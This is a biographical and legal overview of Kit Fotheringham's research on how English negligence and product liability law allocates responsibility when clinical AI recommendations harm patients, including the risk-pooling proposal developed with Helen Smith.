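# Kit Fotheringham: law and artificial intelligence at the University of Bristol

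## Fotheringham's career at Bristol and the law behind the work

Kit Fotheringham is a legal academic who writes about how the law of England and Wales should treat artificial intelligence (AI). Their doctoral project at the University of Bristol Law School was about automated decisions in government, but most of their published work is about medicine. By February 2026 they were a lecturer at Oxford Brookes University. Between 2020 and 2024, Fotheringham and the bioethicist Helen Smith wrote three articles on clinical AI systems, which give clinicians recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. These systems raise the question of who should be legally responsible when a clinician follows a wrong recommendation and the patient is harmed.

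In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith (2024) argued that, under existing law, courts would probably hold the clinician solely negligent, even if the defect was in the software. If they are right, a hospital that buys such software takes on a legal risk that the seller largely escapes.

### Posts and affiliations

The firmest dates come from Fotheringham's University of Bristol staff page, *Mr Kit Fotheringham*. It lists one research project, "Regulatory perspectives on automated decision-making in public administration", which ran in the Law School from 18 September 2017 to 18 April 2025. As of July 2026, the page listed no degrees and had no post under its heading for current positions. Its content was the same in May 2025, so it is weak evidence of anything after that date.

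Some of Fotheringham's work carries other Bristol affiliations. The byline of one post on the Law School's blog gives the Bristol Doctoral College, which supports the university's research students. In 2023 Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues signed *What are the main shortcomings of the 'pro-innovation approach to AI regulation'* as members of the Centre for Global Law and Innovation, a research centre within the Law School. Bristol also lists the 2024 article with Smith under that centre.

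Fotheringham has since become a Lecturer in the Oxford Brookes Law School, according to Oxford Brookes University's *Kit Fotheringham*, and teaches Computer Law and Artificial Intelligence, Equity and Trusts, Land Law, and Tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence). They invite PhD proposals on information technology law, and are open to projects on law and regulation more widely or projects that use socio-legal methods.

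Neither university lists Fotheringham's earlier degrees, any teaching post before Oxford Brookes, or the date Fotheringham started there. Public records also don't show whether Bristol awarded the doctorate. Neither the project's end date nor the invitation to PhD applicants proves that it did. No deposited thesis has been found, but that proves little because universities often delay releasing theses.

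### The doctoral project

Automated decision-making is the use of software, including AI, to make or support official decisions about people. Many people in Britain first noticed it in the summer of 2020. The pandemic had stopped school exams, and Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to adjust the A-level grades teachers had proposed. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of those grades, and the government abandoned it within days.

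Fotheringham's project began three years before that. According to its public description, governments around the world are adopting the technology, and citizens will get good outcomes from it only if it is well regulated. Judging by its title, the project studies rules and regulators more than software. Fotheringham's conclusions are not on the public record.

Someone who thinks a public body has treated them unlawfully can usually seek judicial review, in which a judge checks whether the body stayed within its powers and acted fairly and rationally. The judge can quash the decision, but will not normally replace it or award damages. Judicial review works reasonably well when an official can give reasons for a particular decision, but less well when the reasons lie in a statistical model, or when the same flaw affects thousands of decisions and only one person has gone to court.

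The Law Commission, the statutory body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, has a similar concern. On 9 September 2025 Legal Futures reported, in *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*, that one of the Commission's ten new projects would examine whether public bodies' use of automated decision-making needs new legislation. The Commission thought judicial review "not well-suited" to automated decisions, and said that building a legal framework for them could reasonably count as "the most significant current challenge in public law". Its definition also covers decisions that others make on a public body's behalf, according to Local Government Lawyer. Nothing suggests that the Commission drew on Fotheringham's research, which had ended five months earlier with the question of how the law should handle these decisions still open.

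Fotheringham's own writing on the subject includes a post for the Law School's blog, undated in the blog's listing. Fotheringham, in *'Computer says no'*, asks whether automation is in the public interest. (The title is a catchphrase from the BBC comedy *Little Britain*, in which a clerk types in each customer's request and then refuses it.)

Fotheringham argues that people have an interest in how the public sector runs because it makes up a sizable part of the economy. As citizens they expect good public services, and as taxpayers they help pay for them. The two groups only partly overlap, since most children and some people on low incomes are citizens who don't pay tax, while companies pay tax but are not citizens. Fotheringham adds that some scholars doubt the familiar comparison between a government's budget and a household's, because a state with its own currency adds to the money supply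 when it spends. According to Fotheringham, politicians still treat public money as the collective property of taxpayers and compete for votes by promising to protect it.

The usual argument for automation is about cost. Software that replaces caseworkers might save taxpayers money but leave claimants with worse decisions. Anyone who counts only the saving is treating the taxpayers' interest as the public interest.

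None of this is medical law, which Fotheringham turned to in the joint work with Smith. Their first article appeared in August 2020, nearly three years into the doctoral project. In both official decisions and medicine, software may recommend and a human being signs off, but the legal routes are quite different. A person who objects to an official decision wants a court to undo it, while an injured patient wants compensation and normally has to sue in negligence to get it.

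### Publications

Bristol lists four publications, all of them joint. With the two blog posts, the known record in rough order is:

- August 2020: *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, by Smith and Fotheringham, in the journal *Medical Law International*.
- 2022: *Exploring Remedies for Defective Artificial Intelligence Aids*, by Smith and Fotheringham, in the same journal, on the law of England and Wales after Brexit.
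- June 2023: *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*, by Andrew Charlesworth, Fotheringham, Colin Gavaghan, Albert Sanchez-Graells and Clare Torrible, a 19-page reply to a government consultation.
- 2023: a blog post on the shortcomings of the same white paper, by the same five people.
- September 2024: *Accidental injustice*, by Fotheringham and Smith, in *Future Healthcare Journal*.
- No date: *'Computer says no'*, by Fotheringham alone.

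The five names on the white paper response are listed alphabetically, so Fotheringham's second place doesn't show who wrote what. Fotheringham is first and corresponding author on the 2024 article.

### Negligence in England and Wales

Negligence is the civil wrong of causing harm by breaching a duty to take reasonable care. To win, a claimant has to prove that, more likely than not, the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm.

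The defendant also has to be a person or an organisation, so nobody can sue a piece of software. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) traces many of the legal problems with AI partly to that fact. It also points to the number of parties who may be involved. A small set of organisations develops the largest models, and other firms train them further and build them into products. When something goes wrong, it may be hard to tell which of them is responsible.

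A **duty of care** is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or class of people. The law is settled that clinicians owe one to their patients. For less familiar relationships, courts reason by analogy from established ones, an approach the Supreme Court confirmed in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018).

For a developer, meaning the company that makes and supplies a clinical AI system, the natural analogy is *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). A woman said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle containing a decomposed snail. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a manufacturer could owe a duty to the consumer of its product. But Lord Atkin framed that duty around goods that reach the consumer with no reasonable possibility of anyone examining them on the way. A clinician comes between a clinical AI system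 and the patient, which weakens the analogy.

Courts ordinarily judge breach of duty by what a reasonable person would have done, but for doctors they look to other doctors. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient, John Bolam, suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. Staff had not given him a muscle relaxant or strapped him down, and medical opinion at the time differed on whether either precaution was wise. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. The jury found for the hospital.

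The Bolam test seems to let the medical profession set its own standard, so that a bad habit becomes lawful once enough respectable doctors share it. The House of Lords dealt with this problem in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, had serious trouble breathing in hospital, and no doctor came when the nurses called. He suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. Intubation would have prevented this, but the senior doctor said that she would not have intubated him even if she had come, and the expert witnesses disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis. They expected this to happen rarely, and they did not reject the expert opinion in this case, so the claim failed.

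So Bolitho limits Bolam, but only loosely. Bolam also no longer governs what doctors must tell patients about the risks of treatment. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015, that has depended on what matters to the patient. The Bolam test has a more basic problem with new clinical AI systems, because it assumes a practice that responsible doctors accept, and there may not yet be one for when to follow the software and when to overrule it.

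A clinician who seeks a second opinion from a colleague can avoid liability for negligence. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor put a catheter into the wrong blood vessel of a premature baby and asked a more senior doctor to check it. The senior doctor missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held the senior doctor negligent but not the junior one. However, a senior doctor owes the patient a duty of their own and software does not, so it would be rash to assume that a court would give the same protection to a clinician who had checked with a machine.

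To prove causation, the claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. The standard illustration is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1968). A night watchman who was vomiting went to a casualty department, and the doctor on duty sent him away without an examination. He died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor was at fault, but the claim failed because treatment would have come too late to save the watchman.

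Late diagnosis cases, which are likely to include many claims about clinical AI systems, can be harsher still. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP mistook a cancerous lump for a harmless one, and the delay reduced the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. Because his chance had already been below half, he could not show that the delay had probably deprived him of a cure, and the House of Lords decided by three to two to award him nothing.

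AI makes legal claims harder to prove. The Law Commission explains that even a model's developers may struggle to say why it produced a given output. This does not hinder every claim equally.

A patient who sues the clinician needs to prove only that a careful clinician would not have acted on the output. If the patient sues the developer instead, they have to identify something the company did carelessly, and the evidence for it may be in code and training data they have never seen.

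A later act can also break the chain of causation between an earlier fault and the harm. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, and the courts do not find one lightly. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), a bank employee injured her leg in a fall at work, for which the bank was responsible, and a surgeon then negligently advised her to have it amputated. The bank argued that the surgeon's mistake ended the bank's responsibility, but the Court of Appeal held that only grossly negligent treatment would have done so. It made the bank liable for 25% of the damages for the amputation and the NHS trust that ran the hospital liable for 75%.

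Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. A patient with a claim about NHS hospital care therefore normally sues the trust, and a state indemnity scheme pays the damages, not the doctor. GPs in England have had a similar scheme since April 2019, while clinicians in private practice generally need their own cover. These arrangements make the prediction that clinicians will carry the liability alone somewhat less serious for them, but the court still finds that the clinician was careless, and a professional regulator may investigate.

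**Contribution claims.** When two parties are liable for the same harm to a patient, the patient can recover full damages from either. The party who pays can then claim a contribution from the other under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The court divides the damages between them as it thinks just, and can make one party pay the whole amount.

A hospital that wants a developer to share the cost can claim a contribution under the Act only if the developer is also liable to the patient. If the patient could not have won against the developer on any ground, the hospital has to rely on whatever its contract with the developer provides.

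## The 2020 study with Helen Smith on negligence and clinical AI

Smith and Fotheringham's first joint article grew out of a gap that Smith found during a PhD at Bristol's Centre for Ethics in Medicine. She began with a literature review on opaque clinical AI systems, whose reasoning the user cannot follow. She searched nine databases in February 2018 and checked the websites of three professional regulators, then narrowed the resulting 185 records to 26.

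Most of the writers Smith read agreed that clinicians should answer for the systems they choose to use, but disagreed about developers. One of them, Blay Whitby, thought clinicians and developers should share responsibility, though nobody had worked out the proportions. Smith found no case law on liability, and the discussion of English law she cited dated from 1991. She called for a legal analysis so that clinicians and developers could plan before a patient came to harm.

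She then did that analysis with Fotheringham. Public sources don't record how the two began working together. Their work covered the legal half of Smith's thesis, *Artificial intelligence use in clinical decision-making*, for which Bristol awarded her a PhD on 27 September 2022. The other half was about who ought to be responsible, and in a workshop paper Smith described her work with Fotheringham as its foundation.

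### The negligence analysis

The 2020 article is about patients who are injured after a clinician supervises a clinical AI system and acts on its output. In its abstract, Smith and Fotheringham concluded that the clinician would probably be liable for allowing a defect in the output to reach the patient.

The clinician's duty of care is settled, so a claim against them depends on whether they breached it. The clinician is responsible for catching a mistake even if it started in the software. Fotheringham and Smith later explained that a court would probably see the clinician as the person most "proximate" to the risk. In negligence, proximity means a close enough relationship between the parties. The clinician examines the patient and writes the prescription, while the developer may have no knowledge of the patient.

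The clinician's decision to act on the system's output may also protect the developer. In Smith's summary of the analysis, this decision by the clinician, as the system's user, could be a *novus actus interveniens*. The software only recommends a treatment, so a court might treat the human decision as the real cause of the harm.

This is probably the weakest step. Under *Webb*, even a surgeon's negligence may not break the chain of causation. A developer also sells its system for clinicians to act on, so it is odd to call their acting on it an intervening event. The developer has a better argument if it told clinicians to check every output, because that weakens the analogy with the ginger beer in *Donoghue*. Smith called the analysis speculative.

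Smith and Fotheringham then asked whether this outcome was "fair, just and reasonable" to clinicians, and argued that the law should recognise that developers also owe patients a duty of care. The phrase comes from *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), in which the House of Lords refused to make a company's auditors liable to investors who had relied on its accounts. A court asked to recognise a new kind of duty considers whether the defendant could foresee the harm, whether the claimant and defendant had a close enough relationship, and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable.

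A court would normally ask whether it is fair to impose the duty on the developer. Unfairness to clinicians doesn't settle that, although developers can hardly deny that harm to patients is foreseeable when they design the software to influence treatment. The clinician would still owe a duty if developers owed one too, but the patient could also sue the developer, and the clinician's employer could claim a contribution from it.

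Smith thought causation might be hard to prove even if developers owed a duty. If a patient shows that a company trained its system carelessly, the company can still argue that the clinician would have chosen the same treatment anyway, or that the right treatment would not have helped.

Carelessness is also difficult to prove. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagined two systems that each detect 97% of patients with a dangerous cancer but probably don't miss the same patients. A patient whose cancer one system missed therefore can't prove much by showing that the other would have caught it.

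### Risk pooling

Smith and Fotheringham proposed risk pooling as an alternative to negligence claims. Before clinicians start using a system, everyone who owes patients a duty of care and helps design, deploy or use it would agree to fund insurance against the harm it might do. Smith wanted a separate pool for each system, because a pool covering several companies' products would be more complicated and less transparent.

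An injured patient would claim against the pool and receive compensation without a long lawsuit. A court could examine the members' legal positions afterwards, and each member would contribute according to its share of the liability.

In an invented example, a clinical AI system recommends too high a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and a hospital doctor prescribes it. The patient has a brain bleed, and the damages are £400,000. The table leaves out legal costs and treats the doctor and the NHS trust as one clinical side.

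| What happens | Patient receives | Clinical side pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient wins a negligence claim against the trust alone | £400,000 | £400,000 | £0 |
| The patient wins, and the trust recovers 60% from the developer in a contribution claim | £400,000 | £160,000 | £240,000 |
| The negligence claim fails because the doctor acted reasonably, and the developer is not liable | £0 | £0 | £0 |
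| A pool pays, with a 60/40 split between developer and clinical side | £400,000 | £160,000 | £240,000 |

The pool and the successful contribution claim produce the same figures. With the pool, though, the developer has agreed in advance to pay its share, so the trust doesn't have to win a court case to get the money.

The pool would make the biggest difference to patients whose negligence claims would fail. Smith wrote that the insurance would cover harms when they arise, which suggests that it would pay even if the doctor had acted reasonably. But she did not say what patients would have to prove. If they had to prove that someone was at fault, their claims on the pool could fail for the same reasons as in court.

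Smith compared risk pooling with enterprise liability, which Jessica Allain proposed in 2013 for medical AI such as IBM's Watson. Enterprise liability treats the participants in a joint activity as a single enterprise that is liable for the harm. Under risk pooling, members also compensate the patient collectively, but each contributes only in line with their own liability. Smith expected the shares to change as courts decided cases, and thought that ethical considerations could influence them as well as precedent. Insurers might find it hard to price cover for shares set this way.

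Smith accepted that a pool would not itself make software safer, but argued that it would give its members a financial reason to be careful. Developers might make their systems easier to interpret, show users where the systems fail and train clinicians to use them. Clinicians would have a reason to use them as safely as possible.

These incentives depend on contributions that rise when a system harms people. A pool for a single system helps with this, because better products can't keep a bad product's contributions low. However, a pool for a system with few users would be small, and one severe injury might empty it.

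### The moral crumple zone

Smith felt that the legal analysis was unfair to clinicians. She drew on Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Smith feared that clinicians would similarly protect developers by taking the blame.

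She thought the way developers describe their products encourages this. Her example was an IBM consultant's remark about Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked cancer treatments: "Watson does not make decisions on what a doctor should do." IBM wanted doctors to use the recommendations, but the remark left the decision, and so the responsibility, with the doctors.

In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) later made the full ethical argument that developers and clinicians should share moral responsibility. They adopted a test from Giuliana Fuscaldo, under which people are responsible for a consequence only if they acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. Companies build clinical AI systems voluntarily, and they can foresee that a system will sometimes be wrong and that a clinician will sometimes believe it.

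Clinicians may have less choice about using an AI system if the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, approves it. Their hospital might then buy it, their insurer might expect them to use it, and patients might ask for it.

Smith and colleagues argued that a developer knows a system that keeps learning will make some mistakes, even if the developer cannot tell which ones. They called the system's individual outputs "foreseeably unforeseeable", in reply to the possible objection that nobody can predict them.

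They illustrated this with a model that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death and rated those who also had asthma as low risk. Hospitals treat such patients aggressively, often in intensive care, so fewer of them die. The low rating reflected the effect of that treatment rather than a lower need for it. Nobody used the model on patients, but a busy clinician who followed it might have sent home someone who needed intensive care.

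Smith and colleagues would blame both sides in that case. But it isn't the best example of a helpless clinician, because a competent doctor should know that pneumonia is dangerous for someone with asthma.

Their argument is stronger when the clinician cannot spot the mistake. A hospital buys the system because it can find things that doctors miss, and the developer then warns doctors to double-check it. A doctor is at fault for following a wrong output or rejecting a right one. Smith and colleagues conceded that systems whose outputs could be adequately explained would weaken their case, but they doubted that explanations would keep up with the systems' growing complexity.

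Smith and Fotheringham also considered regulating developers' staff as professionals, like doctors and nurses. They thought it would be nearly impossible to work out which employee had caused a particular bad recommendation, so they preferred to hold the company collectively responsible. Their reasoning would not bind a court, since a company can share the moral responsibility for an injury without being legally liable for it.

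### Who pays in practice

One objection is that clinicians rarely pay damages themselves, because of vicarious liability and the state indemnity schemes. Smith and colleagues replied that a lawsuit can still harm a clinician professionally and personally, and that developers who never pay have no incentive to make their systems safer than profit requires.

The second reply goes too far. Hospitals can refuse to buy a product with a bad record, and developers must also satisfy regulators. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that most diagnostic AI tools have to pass an independent review before clinicians can lawfully use them. Still, a company that expects to pay for injuries has a further reason to prevent them.

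Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, shared Smith and Fotheringham's worry. They thought clinicians could absorb liability as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. The paper's declaration of interests describes Lawton, who leads on clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, as "a potential liability sink". Lawton and colleagues expected patients to keep suing the clinician's employer, because a claim based on the clinician's mistake needs less evidence than one against a developer, and the employer can afford to pay.

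Lawton and colleagues noted that risk pooling schemes are "merely proposals", so for now the clinical side has to rely on contribution claims. They thought that the developer's liability to the patient would be hard to prove, and that the developer's contract might rule out a contribution claim. They suspected that many clinicians would turn the software off.

Lawton and colleagues also suggested changing the software. A diabetes system could predict the outcome of each treatment instead of recommending insulin, and the doctor and patient could then decide together. They thought clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for a decision they understood and had really made. For cases where the prediction itself is wrong, they looked to reform of product liability.

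NHS Resolution, which runs the state indemnity schemes, largely agrees about who will face the claims. In guidance last updated in September 2026, it called claims against NHS organisations "far more likely" than claims against developers. It advises NHS organisations to write contracts that require developers to hold indemnity cover and set out how to recover money from them. A hospital with such a contract could get some of the benefit of a pool without a new law, although the patient would still have to bring a claim first.

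No English court appears to have decided a case in which a patient was harmed after a clinician relied on an AI system. NHS Resolution says in its guidance that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care. In July 2026, 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* said that few cases on AI liability in general had reached the courts.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that tries to clarify how English law applies to new technology, has set out how it thinks courts would approach such cases, though its views don't bind them. The law firm Clyde & Co stressed in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that an NHS trust has a duty of care to its patients that it cannot delegate. The trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI tool was defective. This supports Smith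 and Fotheringham's prediction that the clinical side will pay, but it puts more of the legal responsibility on the hospital and less on the individual clinician.

### When nobody was careless

Smith and Fotheringham's prediction depends on a court finding the clinician careless. Clyde & Co expects defendants to argue that a clinician who reasonably relied on a tool was not negligent, even if the tool was wrong. If the court agrees, the claim against the clinician fails and the patient has to try suing the developer instead.

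Holm and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2021. They imagined a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose guidelines tell her to use an AI system for patients with chest pain. She believes it is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76% probability to one condition, which fits the symptoms, and she starts treating it. The patient turns out to have a rarer condition for which that treatment is dangerous.

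Holm and colleagues thought that most doctors who relied too heavily on AI in this way would not be negligent. As systems improve, fewer patients should suffer from errors, but those who do will find it harder to win compensation. Injured patients would then bear the loss themselves, with little of the liability falling on clinicians.

They proposed no-fault compensation, under which a patient would have to show only that the outcome of their care was unexpected and harmful. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974, and people whose injuries it covers cannot sue for damages. Between 1992 and 2005, patients there had to show medical error. The reforms that removed this requirement gave more people access to compensation but also raised the cost.

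Critics of such schemes argue that removing blame weakens the incentive to be careful. Holm and colleagues acknowledged that governments usually reject the schemes because of cost, and suggested that developers could help pay for a fund. The fund could then sue developers to recover its money when their design was at fault.

A fund like that is much like risk pooling, since both compensate the patient first and settle who pays later. But it would not need a separate agreement for each system, and its rules would clearly cover a patient whose doctor did nothing wrong. If someone will fund it, it is the better proposal for that patient.

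### Following or overruling a better machine

A clinician can also face legal trouble for ignoring the software. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026), the Taskforce found that professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Bettelheim was writing for the American news site Axios, but an English judge would apply the Bolam and Bolitho tests.

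Berz examined how those tests would apply to a system that is more accurate than doctors on average. She concluded that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. Such a system may not be more accurate than the particular doctor using it, or may do badly for patients like the one being treated. A duty could arise only if the system had regulatory approval, a body such as NICE had endorsed it, and the clinician could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

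Once a system meets those conditions, a clinician who departs from it should be able to explain why. A good reason might be that the patient falls outside the group the developer designed the system for, or that there is evidence of bias in its training data, but unease about computers would not be enough.

Endorsement also protects clinicians who follow the system. Berz argued that relying on a tool that NICE recommends would, on the face of it, be reasonable practice. The clinician would still have to respect the tool's stated limits and investigate if other evidence contradicted its output. If courts accept this, Smith and Fotheringham's prediction holds best for systems that nobody has endorsed and for errors that a careful clinician would have noticed. The doctor who could not have detected the mistake, their strongest example of unfairness, has the best defence.

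In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out noise assessments required by law. Berz thought that courts could do the same for patients when a hospital had a duty to keep an AI system's outputs and failed to do so. Clyde & Co advises clinicians to record why they used a chatbot, what they asked it, and why they agreed with its answer.

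## From product liability to a call for legislation, 2022 to 2026

In 2024 Fotheringham and Smith cited their first article and their second, *Exploring Remedies for Defective Artificial Intelligence Aids* (2022), for their finding that the clinician who uses the software may well be liable. A 2023 consultation response cited both articles for the view that the law could treat users of AI unfairly. Neither citation shows which remedies the second article covers or its conclusions about each.

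An obvious remedy for someone injured by a defective thing is product liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. In Great Britain it comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to implement a 1985 European directive. Since Brexit the UK has not had to follow changes to the European rules, and the EU has rewritten them to cover software.

If a clinical AI system counted as a product under the 1987 Act, an injured patient could sue the developer without proving that it owed them a duty of care or had been careless. The hospital would also have a better basis for a contribution claim.

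### Whether software is a product

The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and goods include substances, crops, ships, aircraft and vehicles. Software is not on the list. Parliament mentioned electricity separately, which suggests it did not expect "goods" to cover intangible things.

The barristers' chambers Outer Temple traces the traditional view, that software must be on something physical such as a disk, to cases like *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996). The company had supplied the council with a poll tax program that overstated the local population, so the council set the tax too low and lost more than £1 million. Sir Iain Glidewell, one of the Court of Appeal judges, thought a disk carrying a program was goods but the program alone was not. The company's employee had loaded the program and taken the disk away, so the council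 had received no goods. His remarks weren't essential to the decision, and they concerned contracts of supply, not the 1987 Act.

Oddly, this view means that the same program may be a product if a hospital installs it from a disk but not if the hospital downloads it. Software built into a scanner is more clearly covered, because the scanner is certainly a product and the Act extends to components. The main doubt is about standalone software, which includes many clinical AI systems.

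Patients may also face the argument that bad advice does not make a product defective. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice and not in the printed paper. English courts may consider that decision but don't have to follow it.

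A developer could argue that a treatment recommendation is advice too, but a program that calculates a dose from a patient's blood tests seems closer to a thermometer than to the newspaper. A thermometer also only supplies information, yet one that reads three degrees low is clearly a defective product.

### What a patient would still have to prove

Even if software is a product, the patient has to show that it was defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, taking into account matters such as warnings. Holm and colleagues thought product liability most promising for systematic errors, such as when poor training data leads a system to misclassify an identifiable group of patients.

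A claim over a single missed tumour is harder to win. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court held that blood infected with hepatitis C was defective because patients were entitled to expect clean blood, even though nobody could have identified the infected bags at first. Those bags differed from the rest, whereas every copy of a program is the same. If the program detects 97% of cancers, a patient whose cancer it misses has to persuade the court that people were entitled to expect better.

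Warnings may also help the developer. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), part of an artificial hip broke about three years after surgery, and the High Court held that the product was not defective. The judge thought it relevant that the manufacturer had warned surgeons about fractures. A developer that tells clinicians to check every output could argue similarly, so the warning that helps it against a negligence claim might also help it against a product liability claim.

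The Act has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. The blood authority tried to use it and failed because the risk of infection was known, even though the infected bags could not be identified. The argument by Smith and her colleagues about "foreseeably unforeseeable" outputs is therefore useful in law, because a developer that knows its system will sometimes be wrong will struggle to rely on its inability to predict when.

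### The European directive and the British proposals

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software, including standalone AI. Courts deciding whether an AI system is defective must consider how it learns and changes after sale. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, courts may presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, as long as this is at least probable.

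Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The law firm Weightmans explains in *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* that the directive covers only products marketed after that date. It will therefore do little at first for patients harmed by systems that hospitals already use.

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) urges the government to class AI systems as products subject to strict liability, drawing on the directive. Medical Protection indemnifies doctors against claims, so it has a financial interest in moving some of the cost to developers. Its account of the problem is close to Smith and Fotheringham's, but it instead cites a white paper from the University of York and others on the danger to clinicians. It also expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December because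 of post-Brexit trade arrangements. Patients there could then have claims against developers that would be unavailable to patients in England harmed by the same software.

Medical Protection is inconsistent about the present law. It first suggests that AI "would not appear to readily qualify" as a product, which is fair, but then states flatly that the 1987 Act does not apply to software, a question no court has settled.

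In one of its invented cases, an AI system flags nothing on a chest X-ray, and a consultant radiologist, reassured by this, reports no significant abnormality. Six months later the patient has lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and a review finds an abnormality on the first X-ray that should have led to further tests. Medical Protection thinks both the radiologist and the developer should be liable.

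Calling the software a product would not be enough to produce that result. The patient would still have to show that a system that missed this cancer was defective, and that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference. The patient could also still sue the radiologist for negligence. But calling the software a product would give whoever paid the patient a better chance of recovering some of the money from the developer.

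The Law Commission considered a project on product liability and emerging technology in 2021 but decided that the time was not right, according to *Developing product liability networks for AI systems in the medical context*. It has since reversed that decision, and its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) include whether the definition of "product" should cover software even without a physical medium.

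The Commission opened its consultation on 8 October 2026, and its provisional answer is yes. As set out in the Law Commission's *Product liability*, the new definition would cover AI systems whether developers supply them digitally or on something physical. Other proposals that matter for clinical AI are:

- a clearer framework for deciding what counts as a defect;
- a presumption of defect, which the defendant could rebut, and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties;
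- clearer rules on who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply;
- a time limit of 25 years for harm that stays hidden, in place of the usual ten years from supply.

The Law Commission presents the risk-sharing mechanism as an answer to problems of proof. It may not involve a fund, although it sounds like risk pooling. The Commission also wants to keep the existing defences and update them for digital products.

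These proposals would remove the doubt about software and make defects easier to prove, but they are a long way from being law. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year, and Parliament would then have to legislate. Ministers have newer powers under the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, but those concern product safety rules and, as Medical Protection points out, do not settle who pays for an injury.

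### Two responses to the 2023 white paper

In March 2023 the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed that existing regulators apply general principles to AI. In a joint reply, Fotheringham and four colleagues argued that the government was putting innovation first at the public's expense.

While the group was preparing its reply, one of the five, Sanchez-Graells (2023), complained on his own blog in *What's the rush* that the white paper mostly amounted to doing nothing. He thought that regulators already short of resources needed money to write AI guidance, and that the government was spending it on research and industrial policy instead. He also wanted a new authority to approve public bodies' AI purchases until those bodies had enough expertise of their own. Such an authority would bear directly on the subject of Fotheringham's doctorate,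 but Fotheringham did not sign the post.

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, a publicly funded research programme, sent the government a separate response, *AI regulation* (2023). Helen Smith was one of its 14 authors, but Fotheringham was not involved as an author. *AI regulation* argued that existing law would not allocate responsibility for AI fairly, because courts in England and Wales decide liability using legal structures rather than general principles. It cited both articles by Smith and Fotheringham and recommended "a risk-pooled shared responsibility approach".

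The TAS Hub paper also argued that redress relied too heavily on individual complaints. It called for continuous monitoring of AI systems and a central way to report problems, modelled on the Yellow Card scheme through which patients and clinicians report side effects of medicines. These reports could help with the problem of proof, because a regulator with 200 of them might notice that a system fails for a particular group, which a patient who sees one wrong recommendation is unlikely to notice.

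The response brought the proposal for risk pooling to a government consultation, though one of the proposal's inventors co-wrote it. The response is not evidence that the government considered the proposal.

### The 2024 article

Fotheringham and Smith wrote *Accidental injustice*, a two-page article in a journal of the Royal College of Physicians, more for doctors than for lawyers. They commented on the prospect that the clinician alone would be liable: "We don't think that's on. At all."

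They accepted that negligence law works reasonably well without AI. It deters clinicians from taking undue risks, leaves room for professional judgement and compensates patients. But they objected that a developer whose system works well earns the profits without sharing the risk of failure.

In 2020 Smith and Fotheringham had argued that the law should recognise a duty of care owed by developers. By 2024 they doubted how much the courts could change the law. They wrote that judges extend negligence in small steps and cannot radically change its criteria, so the courts cannot create risk pooling and Parliament would have to legislate.

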